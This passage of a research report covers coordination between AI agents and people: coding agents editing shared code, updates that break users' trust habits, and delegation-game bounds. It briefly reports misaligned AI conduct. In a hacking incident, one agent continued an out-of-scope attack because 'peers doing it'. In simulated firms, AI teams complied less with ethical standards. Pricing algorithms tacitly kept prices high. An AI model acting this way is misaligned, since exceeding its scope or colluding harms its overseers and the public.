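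A planner can also divide the work before anyone starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) reports a test in which one agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the amount. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program never worked when the second agent got no warning or was told only that a teammate might be editing the file. It worked in all 15 runs when a planner told the second agent exactly what would change and merged the first agent's work first. The planner supplied information as well as setting the order of work, and someone had to tell it beforehand which files each job involved.

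Simpler aids can also help. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, found that a shared record of who was doing what cut duplicated work from 78% to zero. In *AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace brought little benefit until agents could also claim files and announce their progress. But more structure does not always help. When *TeamBench* (2026) divided tasks between agents with separate roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points over working alone, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2, and some models did worse.

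### A person and a coding agent

Khatua and colleagues suggest that working with a person and working with another AI require the same abilities, but they tested only pairs of AIs. There is little direct evidence about people working with coding agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which presents a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once, reports a survey of 16 such developers at one company. Fourteen had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits, and 10 were unsure when to intervene. Many of these conflicts may have been between agents rather than between an agent and the developer.

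Some of the agents' failings would probably hurt a human partner just as much, since a developer also needs an agent to read messages in time and do what it has promised. When Mediratta and colleagues' agents worked one after the other, the second sometimes overwrote the first one's code. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled overwriting from 15% to 30% of handovers, apparently because they mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task. An agent that takes over a person's half-finished code could make the same mistake.

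In other ways, coordination is easier for a person and an agent than for two agents. They often take turns, which recovered most of the loss in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. The developer can also read the agent's changes, run the whole program and overrule the agent, so it is clear who announces the plan. But a person and a model have less in common than two copies of a model, and may struggle to develop shared wording, as they did with the tangrams. The results for pairs of AIs therefore probably overstate the difficulty for a developer who takes turns with one agent. They apply better when a developer keeps editing while agents change the same code.

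## Advisers and teammates: what people expect an AI to do

A developer can read a coding agent's changes and run the program before accepting them. Someone taking advice from an AI system often can't check it in this way, and has to decide case by case whether to follow or overrule it. With use, the person learns which cases the system handles well, and the two settle into a division of labour.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts, with 95% accuracy, which discharged patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. If a fifth of her patients are elderly and all the mistakes fall on them, the advice is now wrong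 for one elderly patient in ten, and she still follows it for these patients without question.

Her rule works like a convention. A different rule would have worked just as well if the system had been reliable on different patients, and hers works only as long as the system's mistakes stay where she expects them. But it is one-sided, because she adapts to the system, which, unlike the robots in the assistance games, has no model of her.

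### A better adviser, a worse team

Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers, who inspected objects for defects with an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Or they could press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, such as on blue squares.

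Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These workers did better than those who got no update. For others, the update also added mistakes on objects that Marvin used to judge correctly. They did worse than those who got no update, even though Marvin was now more accurate.

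A simplified version shows why. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and Marvin is wrong about all of these and right about the rest. A worker who has learned this presses "compute" for the blue squares and accepts the other 80 verdicts, earning 80 × 4 cents = $3.20. After a compatible update, Marvin is wrong about only 15 of the blue squares. After an incompatible one, it is right about every blue square but wrong about 15 red circles. The worker then earns, per 100 objects:

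| | Marvin's accuracy | Worker keeps the old rule | Worker has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 80% | $3.20 | – |
| Compatible update | 85% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | 85% | $0.20 | $3.40 |

With the old rule, the worker gains nothing from Marvin's improvement on blue squares, because they never accept its verdict there. They earn 65 × 4 cents but lose 15 × 16 cents by accepting all 15 new mistakes. The heavy penalty makes the drop in earnings larger but doesn't cause it, since earnings would still fall to $2.00 if a mistake lost only 4 cents.

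Relearning takes time to pay off. A worker who spots the new pattern after 20 objects is about 60 cents worse off than without the update. From then on, the better adviser brings in an extra fifth of a cent per object, so making up the loss takes another 300 objects. The experiment had only 75 objects left after the update.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

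*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

In the example, *C* is 65/80, or 0.81, for the incompatible update and 1 for the compatible one. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, *C* would equal the new version's accuracy, so a score means little unless it is compared with that accuracy. The measure also doesn't account for where the new mistakes occur. In the doctor's case, *C* is at least 0.979 even if every remaining mistake is new, because the new version is wrong about only 2% of patients.

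A stricter, personal version of the idea counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the system. Developers with many users can't track when each one trusts it, so Bansal and colleagues use the general score instead.

Ordinary training does little to protect compatibility. When Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000, *C* ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although every classifier improved. Their remedy changes what training minimises to

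*L* + *λD*.

Here *L* is the usual penalty for mistakes, and *D* applies the same penalty again, but only to examples that the old version got right. A larger *λ* penalizes new mistakes more heavily. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that very high compatibility could make the classifier noticeably less accurate.

### Updates to language models

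Improved versions of language models also get some questions wrong that older versions got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested small open models and reported the share of an old model's correct answers that its successor gets wrong, which is 1 − *C*. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, *C* was 0.97 on school mathematics but only 0.71 on a broad test of knowledge, even though average accuracy rose on both. If the two versions' mistakes had been unrelated, *C* on the knowledge test would have been about 0.44, so they still overlapped a lot in which questions they got right.

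Some of those lost answers may have been lucky guesses, which no user could have relied on. Comparing one answer from each version is also unreliable. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models each question ten times and found that comparing single answers missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged a quarter of the unchanged questions as changed.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, avoided this problem by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. (This is a share of all the questions, so it can't be converted directly into *C*.)

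The next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered that score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in format. The drop is therefore closer to a mismatch of conventions than a loss of ability. A program that expects the old format would still reject some of the new answers, even though their content is as good as before.

People also build habits into their prompts. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade search results using fixed prompts. In one set of results, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% under one prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another.

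Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that even a model's mistakes should stay consistent when it is updated, because users may have found ways of coping with them. Their training method steers a new model towards the old one's output where the new one would go wrong. This led to up to 40% fewer cases where the new model failed at something the old one got right.

None of these five studies of language models measured how well people work with the updated versions. The effect on a team depends on how quickly users notice a change, and other research suggests they are slow to notice. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting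 a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites a finding that simply telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. But the doctor would not know which patients to check if told only that something had changed.

### The AI teammate who was a person

After an update, the AI's behaviour changes while the user's expectations stay the same. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) did something closer to the reverse by giving people a human partner and telling them it was an AI.

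Teams of three steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One player controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed. In ten teams, all three players were participants new to the task. In another twelve, the speed controller was "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI that could talk with its teammates. Alice was really an experimenter, expert at the task, speaking through a voice changer.

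The teams with Alice got through fewer rings than the all-human teams, even though Alice was an expert. The difference was statistically significant for the medium and small rings but not for the largest. Alice used the controls about as often as the human speed controllers did, but Alice's teammates pressed theirs more often and talked less than their counterparts in all-human teams. Qin and colleagues suggest that the teammates were trying to make up for shortcomings they saw in the AI.

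The gap was just as clear in rounds where nobody was allowed to talk, so talking less can't be the whole explanation, and the altered voice is an unlikely cause. Over three sessions, people came to trust Alice more and to rate Alice about as helpful as other teams rated their human speed controller, but their teams still did worse. In Hanabi, too, people's opinions didn't match their scores. They clearly preferred one of two agents, although they scored similarly with both.

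The experiment suggests that believing a partner is a machine can harm a team even when the partner is capable. But the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers tested all the human teams first, and Alice used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. They also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams, mostly because of technical faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Alice had also practised behaving consistently, and may therefore have adapted less to teammates than a novice would. In a cleaner test, the same expert would play with every team, and the researchers would tell only half the teams that the expert was an AI.

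### What 106 experiments can and cannot show

If people often misjudge when to rely on an AI, we would expect human-AI teams to do worse than they could. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

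Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. On average, the combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, for example, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73% and people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%.

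Mismatched expectations could explain this pattern, but so could simpler causes. Vaccaro and colleagues mention over-reliance, where people accept advice too readily, and under-reliance, where they ignore it too often. Either can produce the same average score as a bad rule about when to trust the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its users are right half the time when they overrule it. One user distrusts AI in general and overrules it in 30 cases chosen at random. On average, this user gets 71 cases right, 56 of the 70 where they accept the AI's answer and 15 of the 30 where they overrule it. Another user follows an outdated rule and overrules the AI in only 18 cases, all of which it had right. This user also averages 71, with 62 of the 82 accepted cases and 9 of the 18 overruled ones. The first user should overrule the AI less often, while the second needs to learn where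 it now goes wrong.

To distinguish them, researchers would need to know which advice people accepted and whether that pattern changed when the AI's mistakes changed. Bansal and colleagues' experiment came closer because it changed the AI's mistakes while people were using the system.

In many of the 106 experiments, people may not have had a chance to form any rule. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

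With feedback, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.12 on average, and without it the combination fell short by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. The combination then fell short by 0.31 without feedback and gained 0.30 with it, although the gain rests on only 24 results and could be chance. Explanations may help people only if they can find out when to believe them. But no study had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to measure its effect, so some other feature of the studies with feedback may explain their better results.

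### Shared mental models

Psychologists who study human teams call this understanding a shared mental model. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe it as compatible knowledge of the task, such as its goals and procedures, and of the team, such as who does what and who is good at what. Members do not all have to know the same things. A surgeon has to know what the anaesthetist will do and when, but not how to give an anaesthetic.

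One common way to measure shared models is to have each team member rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as speed and altitude for a flight crew, and check how much the ratings agree. Team members can agree and still be wrong, so researchers sometimes also compare the ratings with an expert's. This method works poorly for AI systems because a language model could produce sensible ratings and then act quite differently. Lindley and colleagues therefore distinguish what people believe, what the machine stores, and whether the actions of people and machine fit together.

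One could ask users to predict which cases an adviser will get right, then check their predictions. In the Marvin example, the worker's rule correctly predicts all 100 verdicts before the incompatible update but only 65 afterwards. Lindley and colleagues also cite a method that uses a team's actions in simulated healthcare to infer whether its members' models have diverged.

Studies of human teams have repeatedly linked shared understanding to better coordination and performance. This doesn't prove that building a shared model improves results, since working well together may also help teammates understand each other. This report's most direct evidence for human-machine teams is the role-swapping exercise with a robot, which made the teamwork more fluent.

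In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), Gu, Siu and colleagues propose borrowing the debriefings that military and medical teams hold after a mission or training exercise. A person and an AI agent build a house together in Minecraft, and afterwards the person can replay the session from either point of view and ask GPT-4 why the agent acted as it did. People can use the tool to correct their expectations of the agent between sessions. Gu and colleagues offer it as a basis for research and do not claim it proves that debriefed teams do better.

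Giving everyone the same documents may not be enough. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that files of background information made AI agents more expensive to run but did not generally make them more successful. They also point out that a document can stay the same while its importance to the work changes. If a team drops a plan but leaves it in a shared folder, an agent may keep following it, just as the doctor keeps trusting the advice about her elderly patients.

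## What aligned goals guarantee and what they do not

The doctor's AI system had the same objective before and after its update, but her patients could still end up worse off. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) worked out how much people can lose when they leave decisions to AI agents. In their model, each person delegates to one agent, and only the agents act.

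### A bound on the loss

Each person has a payoff for every outcome, and so does each agent. Let *W* be the people's average payoff from what the agents do, and *W*<sub>max</sub> the highest average the agents could have given them. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the people's loss, *W*<sub>max</sub> − *W*, is at most the sum of three terms:

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | *r* [(*w*<sub>eq</sub> − *w<sub>ε</sub>*) + (1 − *C*)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>eq</sub>)] |
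| Alignment | (4*K*/*n*) Σ *M<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *A<sub>i</sub>*) |
| Calibration | (1/*n*) Σ (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r*) *m<sub>i</sub>* [*v<sub>i</sub>*(best) − *v<sub>i</sub>*(actual)] |

The cooperation term measures how far the agents fall short by their own standards. Their average payoff is *w*<sub>max</sub> at best and *w*<sub>eq</sub> in the worst Nash equilibrium. Agents that respond imperfectly to one another may do even worse, and *w<sub>ε</sub>* is the lowest average that imperfections of a given size allow. *C*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the agents rise above *w<sub>ε</sub>*, as a share of the gap between *w*<sub>eq</sub> and *w*<sub>max</sub>.

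In the alignment term, *A<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if agent *i* has the same preferences as its person and 0 if it has the opposite ones. *M<sub>i</sub>* measures how much that person's payoff varies between outcomes, and *n* is the number of people. *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences.

The calibration term concerns how much weight each person gets. Suppose plan X gives two people 6 and 0, while plan Y gives them 4 each, so Y is better on average. If the first person's agent has payoffs three times as large as that person's, it still ranks the plans the same way and is perfectly aligned. But the agents' average is now 9 for X and 8 for Y, so agents that cooperate perfectly by this measure will choose X. In the formula, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's counterpart of *M<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the ratio *M<sub>i</sub>*/*m<sub>i</sub>*,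 and *r* is a number between the smallest and largest of these ratios. *v<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s payoff on a standard scale, both in the outcome that is best for the people and in the actual one. The term is zero if all the ratios are equal, or if all the agents have identical preferences.

With perfect alignment and calibration, only the cooperation term remains. If each agent also responds perfectly to what the others do, the bound shrinks to *r*(1 − *C*)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>eq</sub>). The bound shows where a loss can come from, but Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave open how agents might prevent it by raising *C*, whether by talking, making commitments or following norms.

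### Two bands and a mammoth

The researchers illustrate the cooperation problem with two bands of hunter-gatherers. Each band can hunt mammoth or gather fruit, and only both bands together can catch a mammoth. Both bands get the number shown:

| | Second band: mammoth | Second band: fruit |
|---|---|---|
| First band: mammoth | 10 | 1 |
| First band: fruit | 1 | 2 |

Suppose each band sends a robot that has exactly the band's preferences. If both robots gather fruit, each band gets 2 instead of 10. Neither robot could do better by switching alone, since that would lower the payoff to 1. In a slightly worse equilibrium, each robot hunts with 10% probability and each band averages 1.9. Even perfectly aligned robots that respond perfectly to each other can therefore lose up to 10 − 1.9 = 8.1.

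If one robot hunts and the other gathers, both bands get 1 and the loss is 9. Under the theory, this is a failure of each robot's individual capability, because each could have done better given what the other did. But each robot's policy may work perfectly with a different partner, so a low score for individual capability can reflect a clash of conventions between two well-made robots.

Goals that are almost identical can lead to even worse results. Sourbut and colleagues proved that, even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its person and the agents' goals are arbitrarily close to identical, there are games whose only equilibrium is close to the worst possible outcome. This can't happen when the goals are exactly the same, because the best outcome is then always an equilibrium, though the agents still have to coordinate to reach it.

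In simulations with small random games, alignment affected people's payoffs more than capability did. The researchers attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also found alignment easier than capability to estimate from data, because a record of what a team did may not show how much better it could have done.

Since people in this model do not act, the result doesn't directly cover the doctor, or Harriet and Robbie. One could apply the inequality to Harriet by counting her twice, once as an agent acting for herself and once as the person Robbie acts for. The cooperation term would then depend on her behaviour as well as Robbie's. Sourbut and colleagues leave games with human players for later research.

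### Waiting for better models

Miscoordination may decrease by itself as AI systems improve. Hammond and colleagues expect this in many cases, though they think more capable systems might make conflict worse. An agent with rival interests can use extra skill to exploit others, which an agent that shares their goal has no reason to do. Many future systems will also come from the same base model, which may make it easier for them to reason about one another.

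Some evidence supports this view, since the best recent models are good at finding out what a teammate knows. But more reasoning led some models to rely on codes their partners did not share. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of somewhat older systems, similarly concludes that agents could reason about their own interests but failed to coordinate well enough to benefit from it.

In some situations, extra intelligence also doesn't help. Two ideal reasoners who choose sides in the corridor once, at the same moment, still match only half the time. A real robot could usually speak, stop, or watch which way the person leans. Hammond and colleagues expect failures mainly where agents can't use such abilities, for example in split-second decisions or where privacy rules stop them from sharing information.

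*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting people is no substitute for working out an arrangement with them. Nobody has data on how people behave around a system that does not exist yet. People may also change their behaviour once they know a system predicts it, and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly as more parties join.

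People reacting to predictions is less of a problem when goals are shared, because a person who wants the robot to predict her correctly has a reason to stay predictable. The missing record is still a problem. The doctor developed her rule about elderly patients by using the system, so the system's developer could not have observed it before release.

### A loyal system has reason to learn

A robot whose only goal is for everyone to get past each other has a reason to find out which side people keep to. One could therefore argue that a fully aligned system would learn our conventions, so one that ignores them is not fully aligned.

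Part of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Hammond and colleagues note that some writers use the word broadly, to include what a system does being good or beneficial. On that definition, a robot that blocks the corridor may count as misaligned, but it could become aligned without any change in its objective if it moved to a building where people keep to the other side.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives another reason to keep the narrower meaning of alignment. If people treat every harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, the term can explain any failure, and nobody can independently test whether a system is misaligned. Großmann recommends setting the target in advance and judging the system against it.

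Under the narrower meaning, a shared goal still gives the system a reason to learn the convention, but the system may be unable to. It needs evidence about the convention and has to recognise that there is something to learn. The two coding agents working on Jinja exchanged ten messages without settling the default value that mattered.

Learning also takes time. A self-driving car with an ambulance behind it can't spend an hour watching how local drivers pull over, and if its first guess is wrong, it may not get a second chance. In Cat and Dog, Alice and Bob discover that they use different codes only when they lose 10 points, which doesn't help them if they play only one round.

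Two parties with the same goal can fail to coordinate because both are learning. Suppose two walkers block each other, and each decides to use the side that would have worked last time. Both switch, so they block each other again, and this repeats for as long as both follow that rule. Each has the right goal and responds sensibly to every failure, but they would get past each other if just one of them stopped switching sides.

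### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, question whether agreement on values should be the aim. They doubt that people would converge on one set of values even with ample time and information. They argue that conventions, norms and institutions, rather than shared values, hold societies together. Rival parties in a legislature disagree about most things but can still pass laws, because their members follow the same procedures.

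On this view, an AI system mainly needs to identify what is appropriate in each setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues propose letting communities adapt the systems they use and dividing decisions about AI behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

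Drivers with different values and destinations coordinate by following the same rules, while two robots with identical goals can block each other. But the drivers do share an important preference, which is to avoid crashing. Lewis's definition of a convention also requires roughly similar preferences. Where preferences conflict, a rule may need enforcement. Leibo and colleagues accept that coercion, self-interest or habit can keep a society stable even when many of its members disagree with its rules.

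A stable arrangement can still be a bad one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that institutions, as well as AI systems, must be aligned with what people value. Setting up institutions for AI agents does not guarantee good outcomes either. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), agents can cooperate effectively and still produce unreliable results, and formal rules can lead to unintended forms of organisation.

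Trivedi and colleagues imagine how this could happen among people who share a goal. In their scenario, junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI system has already marked, while senior ones lose practice at reading scans unaided. Doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their confirmations. The doctors and the system might agree more and more often while catching fewer mistakes. To notice, the hospital would have to check the diagnoses against independent evidence, such as what later happened to the patients.

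### Coordinating on the wrong thing

If both robots preferred fruit to mammoth, better coordination would only make them more reliable at bringing home fruit. If they wanted something harmful, their failure to work together might be the bands' best protection. That is the main argument for putting alignment first. Agents that are good at coordinating without words can also use that skill in ways nobody else wants. Trivedi and colleagues cite the example of pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

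Following what others do can be harmful too. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the AI agents wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

A related argument is that one well-aligned system would be safer than many systems that have to coordinate. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system has to deal with people, institutions and other software. Harriet, for example, can have a coordination problem with just one robot.

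Alignment may well be more important than coordination, but that isn't a reason to put coordination off, because poor coordination can evidently make a team of AI agents less aligned. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to AI agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. Teams achieved the business goals better than single agents but complied less well with ethical standards. Agents that worked on one part of a task lost sight of constraints on the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. Developers therefore can't perfect each model separately and assume that a team of them will behave as well.

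### When a first mismatch is cheap

How much a mismatch matters depends partly on how often the same parties meet. Suppose two walkers choose sides at random until they match, then keep to the sides that worked. On average, they will block each other once. That is 0.1% of 1,000 meetings, but if they meet only once, they have a 50% chance of blocking each other. With ten equally good options instead of two, they would fail nine times on average before matching.

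This calculation assumes that both know to repeat a success, which Bhaskar showed is itself a convention. It also assumes that they recognise each other, but Trivedi and colleagues point out that dealings with AI systems are often anonymous or go through intermediaries. A developer may also retrain a system between meetings, so that what its partner learned no longer applies.

Repeated interaction helps little if the first mistake was irreversible. When an assistant puts a block in the wrong place in Minecraft, the player can quickly remove it, so the assistant can guess without much risk. But nobody can recover the 40 minutes that an ambulance lost behind stalled robotaxis. Hammond and colleagues suggest building ways to undo agents' actions. They also mention the circuit breakers that automatically halt trading in financial markets when prices move too sharply.

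Speed matters because fast decisions leave no time to ask and because AI systems can change faster than their users. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can make changes in days that would take an organisation months. If the doctor's system changed every month and she needed three months to learn where each version went wrong, she would always be using an outdated rule.

Conventions are harder to start in larger groups, but often easier to join. If fifteen people each choose between two sides at random, they all match about once in 16,000 tries. A newcomer to a group that already keeps to the right may need only a few observations. Testing agents individually may not show which convention a group of them will settle on. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that the behaviour of individual agents is not a reliable guide to that of the group.

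A poor convention can last once a large group follows it, and Trivedi and colleagues warn that habits and infrastructure can make it even harder to abandon. An AI system with many users adds a different risk, because a single update can upset all of their expectations at once.
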